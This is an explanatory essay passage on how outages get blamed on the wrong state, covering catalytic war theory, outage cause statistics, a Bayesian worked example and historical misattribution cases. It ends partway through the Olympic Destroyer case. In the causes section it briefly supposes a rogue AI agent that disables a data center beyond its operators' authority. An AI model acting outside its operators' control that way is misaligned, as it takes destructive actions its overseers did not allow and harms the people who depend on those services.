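# Blaming a Rival State for Outages Caused by AI Systems, Criminals or Third States

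## What misattribution of an outage is and where the worry comes from

Misattribution of an outage means blaming a computer failure on a party that did not cause it. Suppose two states are quarrelling over fishing grounds, and one morning the largest cluster of data centers in one of them goes offline. Card payments fail, hospital staff cannot open patient records, and the tax office's website is down. Nobody has claimed responsibility, and the engineers have no explanation yet. By noon a minister has remarked on the timing, and by evening most of the country believes that the other state did it. They may be right, but a botched software update could have caused the same failures.

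The *host state* is the state where the data centers are located, and the *rival state* is the one the host tends to suspect because of existing hostility. After an outage, suspicion follows almost at once, because people already have the quarrel in mind and the evidence is not yet in. An investigation then begins. The *attribution delay* is the time between the incident and a well-supported finding about its cause, and the host's government has to cope with the outage during that time. It may take *interim measures*, which are protective steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as moving hospital systems to another site. It may also respond against the rival by expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions or launching a counter-attack on the rival's networks. Later, the host may withdraw the charge, or the rival may find a convincing way to clear itself. If the host has responded before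 the finding, this correction may come too late to repair much, because the rival may already have retaliated for an action it did nothing to provoke.

### Why one failure reaches so many institutions

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere, together with the power supply, cooling and cables that keep them running. A generation ago, a bank or hospital typically kept its own computers on site. Many now rent computing from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centers and rents out their computers, and a handful of these companies sell most of the world's rented computing. Their customers get cheaper machines and better engineers than they could afford alone, but their systems end up in the same buildings.

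Cloud providers group neighboring data centers into a region and divide the region into zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that a fire in one building should leave the others running. This protects much less well against faults in systems the zones share, such as the software that checks passwords, the directory that turns names into network addresses, and the program that assigns machines to customers. An error in one of these can stop a whole region. Customers can pay for space in a second region, but not all of them do. Some of the people who lose service never knowingly rented anything from the provider. A clinic, for example, may buy its appointment system from a firm whose only database is in the region that failed.

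Shared dependence of this sort can make an accident look like a planned attack. One bad configuration file at one company can take down payments, hospitals and government websites within fifteen minutes, and a minister watching this happen would see roughly what an attack on the country would look like.

### Five possible causes

An accident may be physical (a power failure, a severed cable, a cooling system that fails in a heat wave) or a mistake by the provider's own staff. Criminals usually want money. They break in, encrypt the data so that its owners cannot read it, and demand payment for the key. They may bring down far more than they meant to. A *third state*, meaning one other than the host and the suspected rival, may have a grievance against the host, or its spies may damage a system they only wanted to read. If it wants the other two to fight, it also has a reason to run a *false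 flag*, an operation that plants evidence pointing to someone else.

A host is sometimes right to suspect a hostile neighbor, and one that was never willing to accuse anybody would be an inviting target.

AI systems are the newest possible cause of a misattributed outage. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes many steps on computers by itself to complete a task, and it becomes a *rogue AI system* when it acts outside the authority and control of those who run it. Such a system might disable a data center while doing a task that its operators set for harmless reasons. No government would have ordered the act, and the operators might not know about it until it was reported. They could be in the rival state, a third state, or the accusing state itself.

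These causes overlap. Some criminal groups work for a government, and others operate undisturbed because a government finds them useful. If an AI agent run by a company in the rival's capital misbehaves, the evidence correctly points to the rival's territory even though its government was not involved. Before weighing the evidence about a particular outage, the host should ask how often each cause produces outages of that kind (the *base rate*).

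### From the machine to the motive

*Attribution* means deciding who caused an incident, and it has several levels. If engineers rule out an accident and trace the commands that shut down the servers to a computer in the rival's capital, they have identified a machine but little else. Intruders commonly work through rented or hijacked computers, and the owner of this one may know nothing about it.

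The next level above the machine is the person who typed the commands or, if an AI agent issued them, the person who launched the agent and the instructions that person gave. The level after that is the organization, such as a gang, a company or a military unit. State responsibility is a separate question and a matter of degree, because a government can order an operation, pay for it, tolerate it, or fail to notice it. The top level is intent. Spies who crash a server while copying files from it have committed a hostile act, but they have not started a war. A host that names the right state but the wrong motive has not misattributed the outage in the strict sense, though the damage may be just as great.

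Uncertainty compounds from one level to the next. If investigators are 90 percent confident at each of the five levels, given that they have the levels below it right, the chance that the whole finding is correct is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. A cabinet that hears "90 percent" five times in one briefing could easily think the finding is more certain than that.

Investigators do not always work through the levels in this order. An informant in a foreign ministry may reveal which state was behind an operation before anyone has found the machines used in it, and forensic work on the machines then serves as a check. But all five levels assume there is a culprit, so investigators who begin by asking who did it have already skipped the possibility that nobody did.

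### Catalytic war

Long before cloud computing, strategists worried that an outsider could set two powers against each other by hiding behind one of them. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American writers feared that a small or newly nuclear-armed state would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction without being changed itself. The standard definition, which goes back to Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962), is a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed opponents induced by a third party's actions. In the theory as the political scientist James Johnson describes it in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), the victim blames the wrong state for the third party's attack and retaliates, starting a "chain reaction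 of retaliation and counter-retaliation".

In 1959, Arthur Lee Burns wrote a Princeton monograph on the rationale of such a war. Johnson lists him among the scholars who thought that a minor nuclear power might be tempted to provoke one, expecting the superpowers to ruin each other and leave it largely intact and able to dictate how the war ended.

Herman Kahn, the best-known nuclear strategist of the period, was less convinced. His essay in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, ranks five ways a nuclear war might start, roughly from most to least likely, with accident first and catalytic war last. He doubted that a government would run so great a risk merely to move up two places in the ranking of powers. More important, he thought, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt slow-reacting systems "with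 a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war, which would make it hard for an outsider to start one.

Kahn did take one version seriously. An ambitious third nation has a great deal to lose, but a desperate one, which thinks that only a wider war can solve its problem, may see things differently. His example was an India that was losing a war against China and hoped to draw in the United States. He also suggested a looser definition, under which any use of military or diplomatic power to embroil larger nations counts as catalytic. The First World War fits that definition, with Serbia and Austria as the catalysts. However, the looser definition does not require disguise, and the events of 1914 did not depend on anyone mistaking one state for another.

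Some also doubted that the instigator would survive. Fred Iklé argued in 1960 that a small power that hid its role at first would still face almost certain destruction if its plot was discovered, and Johnson's notes cite others who pointed out that the war might engulf the country that started it. Better early-warning systems and better communication channels between Washington and Moscow reduced the danger further. When Johnson returned to the subject, he described catalytic war as a concept that many considered unworkable.

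### Accidents and decisions

The same writers also considered accidents that look like attacks, which bear more directly on a failed data center than third-party plots do. Kahn imagined an American Polaris submarine that launches missiles at the United States by mistake. Even if its commander warned Washington before they landed, war could follow. Soviet observers might see the explosions, not know whose missiles they were, and decide that waiting was too dangerous. American leaders, who knew that the Soviets were innocent, might strike first because they feared that reaction. The victim in this example knows within minutes who fired the missiles, but that does not help because the other side cannot be sure that the victim knows. Kahn wanted measures that would make communication easier and "make waiting safe".

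"Accidents do not cause war," the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). "Decisions cause war." He argued that an accident, a false alarm or a piece of mischief can trigger the decision, so preventing war requires constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. He discussed Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. In his retelling, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, British and American gestures against Cairo lead to the bombing of Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Someone had to decide quickly, and the survivors now believe he decided wrongly.

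Schelling also pointed out that the danger depends on each side believing that striking first brings an enormous advantage, and knowing that the other believes it too. These beliefs make leaders rush. If an hour's head start brought no advantage and an hour's delay did no harm, they could wait for better evidence. That condition is hard to meet for two nuclear powers in a crisis. It should be much easier to meet when a payment system has failed, unless the host's leaders think the outage is the start of something larger.

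### Johnson's case for reviving the idea

Johnson thinks the Cold War verdict is outdated. It assumed a government with territory to lose, whereas he considers terrorists, criminals and groups that act for a state. A group with apocalyptic aims may not care about retaliation, and it does not need a nuclear weapon. It can try to convince one nuclear power that another is about to attack by tampering with early-warning systems or flooding the public and the intelligence services with forgeries. Johnson therefore defines catalytic war broadly, to include simulated attacks and false alerts. He names four conditions that make such a deception easier: the volume of information that reaches commanders, the automation of nuclear command systems, the ease of making fake news and video, and the larger number of nuclear-armed rivals.

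Johnson illustrates the argument with fictional scenarios. In one, a non-state group attacks States B and C under a false flag, and each believes the other is responsible. B strikes C to prevent an attack that C never planned, and C sees the strike as unprovoked aggression. He argues that leaders in a crisis already assume the worst of each other and are less likely to do the patient work that confident attribution requires. In another scenario, insurgents supported by State A send a swarm of small autonomous drones to spy on State B. B's officials believe that no group could have the technology without a sponsor, so they attribute the operation to A and see it as the prelude to an attack. A host whose data centers failed in a technically impressive way could follow the same reasoning. That reasoning becomes less reliable whenever a new tool makes impressive techniques available to more people.

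Johnson's one real case of two nuclear-armed states at odds over a falsehood is a mild one. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister believed the report and replied on Twitter with a veiled threat, a reminder that his country had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defense ministry said the report was fictitious, and that denial seems to have been enough, in the absence of any crisis between the two countries. In a piece for the Modern War Institute, Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. He also concedes that an attack on nuclear command systems is beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to lower the barrier, and he wants wargames to test how far his four conditions affect decisions. His article describes plausible mechanisms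 but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### When nobody wants the war

In most of this literature, someone means to deceive. Johnson treats catalytic war as a form of accidental war because the two belligerents never make a properly informed choice to fight, but even in that account a third party deliberately sets off the war. A deliberate act can also cause a crisis that was not its aim. In the drone scenario, the insurgents intend to spy, and the crisis is a by-product.

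*Catalytic escalation*, in the sense that fits outages, is conflict between two states set off by the act of a third party, whether or not the third party intended it. Deliberate catalysis needs someone who wants the quarrel, such as a third state that takes down a region and leaves the rival's fingerprints behind. In accidental catalysis the gang wanted a ransom, the technician wanted to install an update, or the AI agent was completing a task, and the host's own suspicion supplied the rest. (A burst cooling pipe is no one's act. A conflict that grew out of it would be accidental war of the kind that Kahn put at the head of his list.)

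The old objections apply unevenly to deliberate and unwitting catalysts. Iklé's argument, and Kahn's about the risk to the instigator, depend on a planner fearing the consequences, so they don't apply to a technician who has no idea that he is about to start anything. Nor do they apply to a rogue AI system, unless fear of the consequences leads its operators to control it better. But an unwitting catalyst has less reason to hide than a state that planted evidence, which will keep defending that evidence. A cloud provider usually has to explain to its customers what went wrong, and a gang that wants payment has to make contact, so there is some chance that the truth will come out without anyone forcing it.

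Kahn's other objection, which he thought more important, applies whatever anyone's motives are. If the host's procedures include enough points at which to stop between the first suspicion and the order to respond, it matters less whether the outage was deliberate. Kahn wanted nuclear forces to have such stopping points because radars occasionally give false alarms. In 1960 he wrote that the two powers, which had yet to adopt them, would probably do so. A cabinet facing an angry public and hospitals that are offline may have to improvise these stopping points during the outage.

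## How likely a hostile state is when data centers go dark

During an outage, a cabinet would want to know what share of large data-center failures foreign governments cause. Nobody publishes that number, but several organizations count outages by cause, and their peacetime figures suggest that hostile states cause at most a small share.

### What the outage counts measure

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and studies their reliability, surveys operators every year. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of those who answered in 2025 had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years. Asked about the main cause of the latest one, 45 percent named power, which usually fails because of problems with backup batteries, switches or generators. Only 96 operators answered that question, so the margin of error would be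 about ten points either way even if they were a random sample. In another Uptime survey, from early 2026, network trouble was the most commonly named cause of failures in computing services generally.

Operators told Uptime which part of the system failed, but not who made it fail. A failure listed as "power" could be due to a worn-out battery, a careless electrician or a saboteur. Donnellan and colleagues note a rise in outages linked to information security, but say these now include wrong settings and botched patches as well as attacks.

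Uptime also tracks outages reported in the news and on social media, and found 122 in 2025. The ten major ones that Donnellan and colleagues describe include four software or configuration faults, two fires, a cooling failure and three ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. They attribute none of the ten to a state. They rate the accuracy of public reports as poor, though, and warn that the collection is skewed toward big consumer services in countries with an open press. For some outages, nobody disclosed a cause.

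European telecom operators have less choice about what they disclose, because they must by law report significant incidents to national regulators, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) lists 188 reports for 2024: 113 system failures, 35 human errors, 25 natural events and 15 malicious actions (8 percent). From 2012 to 2024, malicious actions made up 114 of 1,930 incidents, or 6 percent. Portugal's regulator received 6 percent more notifications in 2025 than the year before, and *Anacom says security incidents increased by 6% in 2025* (Lisboeta News, 2026) gives the main causes as supplier failures and accidents or natural events.

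Even if foreign governments had ordered every malicious incident in ENISA's 2024 data, they would have caused at most 8 percent of all incidents. The true share is probably far smaller. Arson, cable cutting and cable theft accounted for all the service time lost to malicious incidents that year, and thieves have their own reasons for stealing cable. But foreign saboteurs might also set fires and cut cables, and ENISA classifies malicious incidents by method, so its figures don't show who was responsible.

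The size of an outage is also weak evidence of its cause. ENISA measures size in user hours, the number of affected users multiplied by the hours they went without service. In 2024, users lost about 12 million user hours in the average malicious incident, compared with 5 million for a system failure, 11 million for a human error and 24 million for a natural event.

Undersea cables matter here because a data center is useless to distant customers if its cables break. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts 150 to 200 faults a year. It attributes 70 to 80 percent to accidental human activity, mainly fishing and ships' anchors, and the rest to natural hazards or technical failures, leaving none for sabotage. TeleGeography's *Is It Sabotage?* gives a similar average of 199 faults a year between 2010 and 2023. About two-thirds of these are classed as "external aggression",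 an industry term for damage by fishing and transport vessels that a minister could easily mistake for hostile action.

Dragging an anchor on purpose does much the same damage as dragging one by accident, so calling a fault "accidental" in these statistics requires a judgment about intent. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found 44 publicly reported cases of damage in 2024 and 2025. The cause was unknown in 31 percent of them and a dragged anchor in 25 percent. Those 44 are a small part of all the faults in the period and probably unrepresentative, since a break in the Baltic or off Taiwan attracts reporters. Some suspicions of sabotage are also later dropped. In its review of the second quarter of 2026, the maritime intelligence company Windward described a shift from suspected sabotage to confirmed accident.

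### Several sites at once

All these figures describe ordinary outages, most of which involve one building, one company or one cable. A government that has lost sites belonging to several operators faces a much rarer event. Accidents may well cause a smaller share of such events than of outages in general, but the size of the difference is unknown because none of these sources gives separate figures for the causes of multi-operator losses.

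Some accidents do spread widely. A faulty update can reach every region that a cloud provider runs, and separate companies may depend on the same power grid, fiber route or software supplier without realizing it. Donnellan and colleagues found that only 39 percent of 310 operators covered systemic risk from third parties in their assessments. So in the first hour of an outage, operators may not know which dependencies they share. New data centers built for AI add to the uncertainty, because Uptime doesn't yet cover them in detail and considers their failures poorly understood.

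The average attack is also hitting more targets. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project that records politically relevant cyber operations, counted 179 operations against EU targets in 2025, down from 211 in 2024. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, reports that the number of targets still rose from 357 to 388, or from 1.7 per operation to 2.2. It is therefore less unusual than it was for several organizations to fail together, whether by accident or because of an attack.

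### The Gulf, March 2026

States sometimes attack data centers. On March 1, 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Two of the three zones in the Emirati region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and the system was designed to survive the loss of one. Several large banks, two payment firms and the region's main ride-hailing app reported disruptions. According to Uptime, it was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

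AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. AWS declined to comment on the claim, but the American military runs some of its computing on AWS. A host country has better grounds for suspecting a state if its data centers serve an army at war, its own or an ally's, than if they handle only civilian work such as payroll.

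The host governments hardly needed an investigation to identify the attacker. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a site in the Emirates and caused sparks and fire, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, and it named drones late the following day. By then Iran was openly firing on Gulf states that host American bases, and nobody had to trace commands through rented computers. The strikes show that a state will destroy data centers in wartime and admit it, but they are weak evidence of how often states secretly disable them with cyberattacks in peacetime.

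Even when a state says it attacked a data center, the claim needs checking. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's central data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. According to AWS, the Bahrain region had been unavailable since April.

The strikes also suggest that a wider outage is not necessarily more likely to be an attack. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts the local and limited disruption from the drones with earlier AWS software faults, which caused trouble around the world. If services fail on four continents in the same minute, a bad software update is a better first guess than a drone strike.

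Hostile states' cyber operations may also be growing more disruptive. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) found disruptive elements in over 69 percent of the operations attributed to actors of Russian origin, and it reports that defenders thwarted a severe attack on Poland's power grid. Because the 69 percent covers only operations already attributed to Russian actors, it doesn't show what share of all disruptions Russia causes. A host therefore can't use it to estimate how likely it is that a given outage was a hostile act.

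### Bayes' rule, with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gets from one question to the other. It begins with the base rate of each cause, or an estimate of it, and multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence at hand if that cause were the true one. It then divides by the total of these products over all the causes:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ the sum of P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) over every cause

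The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 90 percent of serious outages in a country are accidents, that criminals cause 6 percent, the rival state 2 percent, a third state 1 percent and AI agents 1 percent. One afternoon, sites belonging to three different operators fail within an hour. The chance of that pattern is 0.01 if the cause was an accident, 0.05 if it was criminals, 0.40 if it was either state and 0.20 if it was an AI agent. The easiest approach is to imagine 10,000 serious outages and count how many would look like this one.

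| Cause | Outages per 10,000 | Chance of this pattern | Outages with this pattern | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 | 35% |
| Criminals | 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 12% |
| Rival state | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 31% |
| Third state | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 15% |
| AI agent | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 8% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 260 | 100% (rounded) |

Rare evidence has raised the probability that the rival caused the outage from 2 percent to 31 percent. It is reasonable for a minister to suspect the rival, and an adviser who dismisses the idea because nearly all outages are accidents is ignoring that evidence. But an accident is still slightly more likely, and the odds are better than two to one that the rival didn't do it.

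If the analyst considers only accident and the rival, the total falls to 170 outages, 90 from accidents and 80 from the rival, and the rival's share rises to 47 percent. This happens without any new evidence about the rival, because the analyst has forgotten the criminals, the third state and the AI agents and divided their probability between the two remaining explanations.

People can make the same mistake after engineers rule out an accident, by concluding that the rival must be guilty. In the example, ruling out accidents leaves 170 outages. The rival caused 80 of them, which is again 47 percent (the match is a coincidence) and less than half.

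The 90 percent estimate for accidents is close to the ENISA data, in which 92 percent of incidents in 2024 were not malicious, though those were telecom incidents and mostly in countries at peace. The split of the other 10 percent among criminals, states and AI agents has no such support. ENISA doesn't sort malicious incidents by perpetrator, and neither ENISA nor Uptime has a category for AI agents.

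The chance that each cause would produce the pattern is even harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the three operators turn out to share a power substation, which makes an accident five times as likely to take them all down together. Then 450 accidents fit the pattern. If the other figures stay the same, the probability that the rival is responsible falls to 13 percent and the probability of an accident rises to 73 percent. (The other figures might change, since an attacker could also target the substation.) Calling the electricity company to check for a shared substation could therefore do more to identify the cause than a week of forensic work.

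### Starting from a crisis

Suppose instead that the two states are already in a crisis, and that the host's analysts start by giving the rival a probability of 10 percent and accidents 82 percent, leaving the others unchanged. After the same three failures, the rival's probability is about 70 percent and that of an accident is 14 percent. The whole difference from the earlier result comes from what the analysts expected beforehand. If they also ignore every cause except the rival and accidents, the rival's probability reaches 83 percent.

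A higher starting share may be correct. An analyst in Abu Dhabi in the first week of March 2026 would have been foolish to give Iran the same chance as in a quiet year. But a higher share should rest on something the rival has done or prepared to do, such as attacks on similar targets or intruders found in the operators' networks. CERT-EU, which defends the computers of the EU's institutions, classed 38 percent of the malicious activity it recorded in 2025 as espionage or prepositioning, which means gaining hidden access for later use (*Threat Landscape Report 2025*). A rival with such access at all three operators could switch them off together. If analysts raise the starting share only because the rival is unpopular that week, the 70 percent mostly reflects their own hostility.

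A crisis is also easy to count twice. The minister who remarks on the timing of the outage is treating the crisis as evidence against the rival, which is legitimate if done once. But if the analysts have already raised the rival's starting share to 10 percent because of the crisis, counting the timing again makes the case look stronger than it is.

A crisis may also change what other parties do. A third state that wants the two to fight has more reason to act when they are already close to fighting. If its starting share rises from 1 percent to 5, and the share for accidents falls by the same amount, the same three failures imply a 55 percent chance that the rival is responsible, instead of 70, and a 27 percent chance that the third state is. Analysts who raise only the rival's starting share are assuming that the crisis doesn't affect what anyone else does.

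## Past outages and intrusions blamed on the wrong party

### Individuals mistaken for a state

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for a possible war with Iraq, Pentagon officials had to judge who was breaking into the Department of Defense's computers. Over more than three weeks, intruders got into at least 11 of its unclassified systems. They used a well-known hole in an operating system, planted programs to collect data, and came back later to retrieve it. Nothing stopped working, but the systems handled logistics, administration and accounting, which the military needs to deploy troops. The National Security Archive (2023), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the records of the case, which the government called Solar Sunrise.

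Iraq was the obvious suspect. It had closed several sites to weapons inspectors, and Washington was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Investigators found that some of the intruders' traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The timing, targets and route were all consistent with an Iraqi attempt to hamper the deployment.

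John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, described the officials' thinking a few weeks later (Kozaryn, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, 1998). After about a week, they thought the intruders were probably hackers, but they couldn't be sure because part of the trail ran overseas. The slides of a later Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, list a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case and hackers as the most likely one, because the intrusions had some features of hackers' games and nobody had used the access to do damage.

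The Pentagon's response was defensive, so it made sense whether or not Iraq was guilty. Staff went onto 24-hour shifts, a crisis team patched vulnerable machines and sent specialists to the worst-hit bases, and planners prepared for the loss of the network. Investigators meanwhile sought nine court orders to follow the trail, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. During the trace, they quietly kept the intruders out of new sites and fed them worthless files. The trail led to a house in Cloverdale, California. On February 26, 25 days after the first break-in, the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys, and in March the Israeli police arrested the teenager who had been coaching them.

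The Emirates connection had alarmed the Pentagon more than it should have. An Iraqi operation might well have used that route, but so might anyone trying to hide their location, and the boys' route also ran through Harvard and a computer in Texas.

An intrusion's trail can also make a victim look like the attacker. In 1994 a hacker called Datastream broke into the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory and used it to copy data from a "Korean Atomic Research Institute" while investigators watched. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they couldn't tell whether the institute was in North or South Korea, and they worried about how the North would react. If it had been in the North, engineers tracing the theft would have found that it came from an American military computer. The institute was in South Korea, and Datastream was a British schoolboy.

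The 2016 attack on Dyn caused much more disruption. Dyn, a New Hampshire company, ran part of the internet's directory of network addresses. On October 21, attackers flooded it with traffic from a *botnet*, a large group of hijacked devices, which in this case included internet-connected cameras and video recorders. Twitter, Netflix, Amazon and PayPal became unreachable or unreliable for several hours.

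American officials disagreed on the first day. One senior intelligence official told reporters that it was a "classic case of internet vandalism" and didn't look like a state's work. Two others said early analysis pointed to attacks that were "Russian in origin", though the forensic work was far from complete, according to NBC News' *Who Shut Down the Internet Friday?*. That phrase could mean the Russian government, Russian criminals, or machines in Russia. Many readers would have assumed it meant the government, because the United States had accused Russia of interfering in the presidential election two weeks earlier.

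The month before the Dyn attack, the security expert Bruce Schneier published *Someone Is Learning How to Take Down the Internet*, an essay about a series of careful probes against companies that run the internet's basic services. Schneier (2016) thought a large state was behind the probes and named China and Russia as his first guesses. The day after the Dyn attack, Schneier (2016) wrote in *DDoS Attacks against Dyn* that almost nothing was known about it, but that he didn't think it was China. He suspected a link to recent attacks on the journalist Brian Krebs. Yet a course text from The Open University quotes his September guess as if it were about Dyn, so a student could wrongly conclude that he blamed China and Russia for that attack.

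A group calling itself New World Hackers also claimed credit, and WikiLeaks asked its "supporters" to stop. The security company Flashpoint judged with medium confidence that these claims were false and instead found links to a hacking forum, IT-Online reported. Four days after the attack, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the culprit appeared to be a non-state actor. He called the finding preliminary and would not entirely rule out a state, according to CBS News' *Intelligence Director*.

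A conviction confirmed his view more than four years later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* describes how a person who was a minor at the time, working with others, had tried to knock Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline. Dyn provided services to Sony, so the attack also disrupted others who relied on Dyn. The botnet was a variant of Mirai. PBS recounts that a leading expert had thought a nation might have built Mirai, but it was the work of three friends in their early twenties who wanted an advantage in the business of hosting *Minecraft* servers.

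A cabinet that judged the attackers by the scale of the damage would have been badly mistaken. They wanted to annoy gamers, but they disabled a large part of the web because so many companies depended on the same supplier.

### Harmless events mistaken for attacks

In November 2011 a water pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois. No customer lost water. A repairman checked the logs of the pump's control system and found that someone had connected from a Russian internet address five months earlier, using the name of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor whose company had helped set up the system.

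The water district told a state agency, and the case reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center. On November 10 the center issued a report, "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which alleged that an intruder in Russia had turned the control system on and off until the pump failed. A security consultant wrote about the report and gave it to journalists. By November 18, Krebs on Security (2011) was reporting that a cyberattack might have destroyed the pump and seemed to be part of a larger intrusion at an American software company. Others compared the incident to Stuxnet, the computer worm that had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

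ICS-CERT, the federal team that deals with attacks on industrial control systems, learned of the report on November 16. According to its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), the team examined a log file, found nothing in it to support the story, and sent people to inspect the plant and interview staff. On November 23 it announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion. The correction came 13 days after the state center's report and one week after ICS-CERT learned of it.

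The Associated Press (2011) reported that Mimlitz had been on vacation in Russia with his family in June when someone from the water district called his cell phone and asked him to check some data. He logged in and checked it without mentioning where he was. When investigators saw the record of this login in November, they assumed that a thief had stolen his password. Mimlitz said they could have cleared the matter up at once by phoning him. According to Chicagoist's *Illinois Water Facility Hacking Story Debunked* (2011), the pump had worn out.

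The log correctly showed that Mimlitz's account had connected from Russia, but the first investigators inferred a stolen password, a hostile foreigner and a sabotaged pump without checking any of those steps. They also had to explain why a saboteur would break in during June and wait until November for the pump to fail. The federal team publicly named the utility, a step it called highly unusual, only because someone had already leaked the story. Without the leak, the state center's mistake might have stayed on file as an unconfirmed Russian intrusion and made the next suspected one seem more likely.

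Five years later, officials accused Russia over an incident in which nothing had failed. On December 29, 2016, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials in retaliation for interference in the election. The same day, federal agencies published a list of internet addresses and other technical traces linked to the Russian hacking campaign, which they called Grizzly Steppe, so that compancould search for them. The next morning the Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility in Vermont, began scanning its computers. When an employee opened a laptop to check his Yahoo email, the scanner raised an alert, and the utility disconnected the laptop and told the federal government.

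That evening at about eight o'clock, the *Washington Post* reported, citing anonymous officials, that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The laptop wasn't connected to the systems that control the grid. Neale Lunderville, the utility's general manager, said the paper first tried to reach his staff ten minutes after publishing. The *Post* said it had contacted the state's two main utilities earlier, but an archived copy of the first version doesn't mention any attempt to do so, according to Connecticut Public's *Botched Washington Post Report Launches Burlington Electric Into National Spotlight* (2017).

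That night, without waiting for more evidence, Vermont's governor, Peter Shumlin, said that "one of the world's leading thugs, Vladimir Putin" had been trying to hack the grid, as quoted in MPR News' *U.S. officials say Russia hacked a Vermont utility* (2016). He called for a full federal investigation, and Senator Patrick Leahy also condemned Russian hacking. Shumlin's accusation had followed from one laptop's connection to an email service in less than a day.

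The utility's wording had encouraged the mistake. Its first statement, on Friday, said it had "detected the malware" used in the Russian campaign (Burlington Electric Department, 2016). By Saturday it referred only to a type of internet traffic that federal officials had also seen elsewhere in the country. The claim about the grid collapsed the same night, and Seven Days' *Morning Read* (2017) quotes the editor's note withdrawing it, which the *Post* added a day after publication. The claim about Russia lasted until Monday, three days after the alert. By then investigators had found evidence that the incident was not part of a Russian effort against the utility. The laptop contained a package of tools that ordinary criminals use and that did not appear to be related to Grizzly Steppe.

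The alert was weak evidence from the start. *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, a follow-up *Post* article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that at least 30 percent of the listed addresses were widely used ones, including servers belonging to Amazon and Yahoo. The government also warned in its document that some traffic from these addresses might be legitimate. Federal officials had shared the indicators with executives in 16 sectors, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Utility Cyber Attack that Wasn’t, for Now*. When that many organizations search for addresses that millions of people use, somebody is almost certain to find one even without a Russian operation, so the alert should not have made anyone much more confident that Russia was responsible.

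### States disguised as someone else

In both of those episodes, suspicion fell on an innocent state. A state can also deliberately direct suspicion at someone else. On the evening of April 8, 2015, hackers took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde's channels off the air for several hours. They also took over its website and social media accounts and posted messages in the name of a "CyberCaliphate" that claimed to support the Islamic State. Islamist gunmen had murdered staff members of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier, and France was already bombing the Islamic State in Iraq.

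French ministers visited the broadcaster's headquarters the next day, and anti-terrorism prosecutors opened an inquiry. About two months later, investigators and the security company FireEye turned their attention to APT28, a group that researchers associated with the Russian state. In April 2025, ten years after the attack, the French government formally attributed it to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The disguise worked partly because the public already had a plausible enemy in mind, so a slogan and some propaganda were enough for the first day. The attack gave any French official who wanted to step up the bombing a reason to do so, but there's no sign that it changed French military policy.

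The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, was more elaborately disguised. During the opening ceremony on February 9, malware later named Olympic Destroyer wiped computers belonging to the organizers. The Wi-Fi and the Games' website stopped working, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Technicians restored most services by the next morning.

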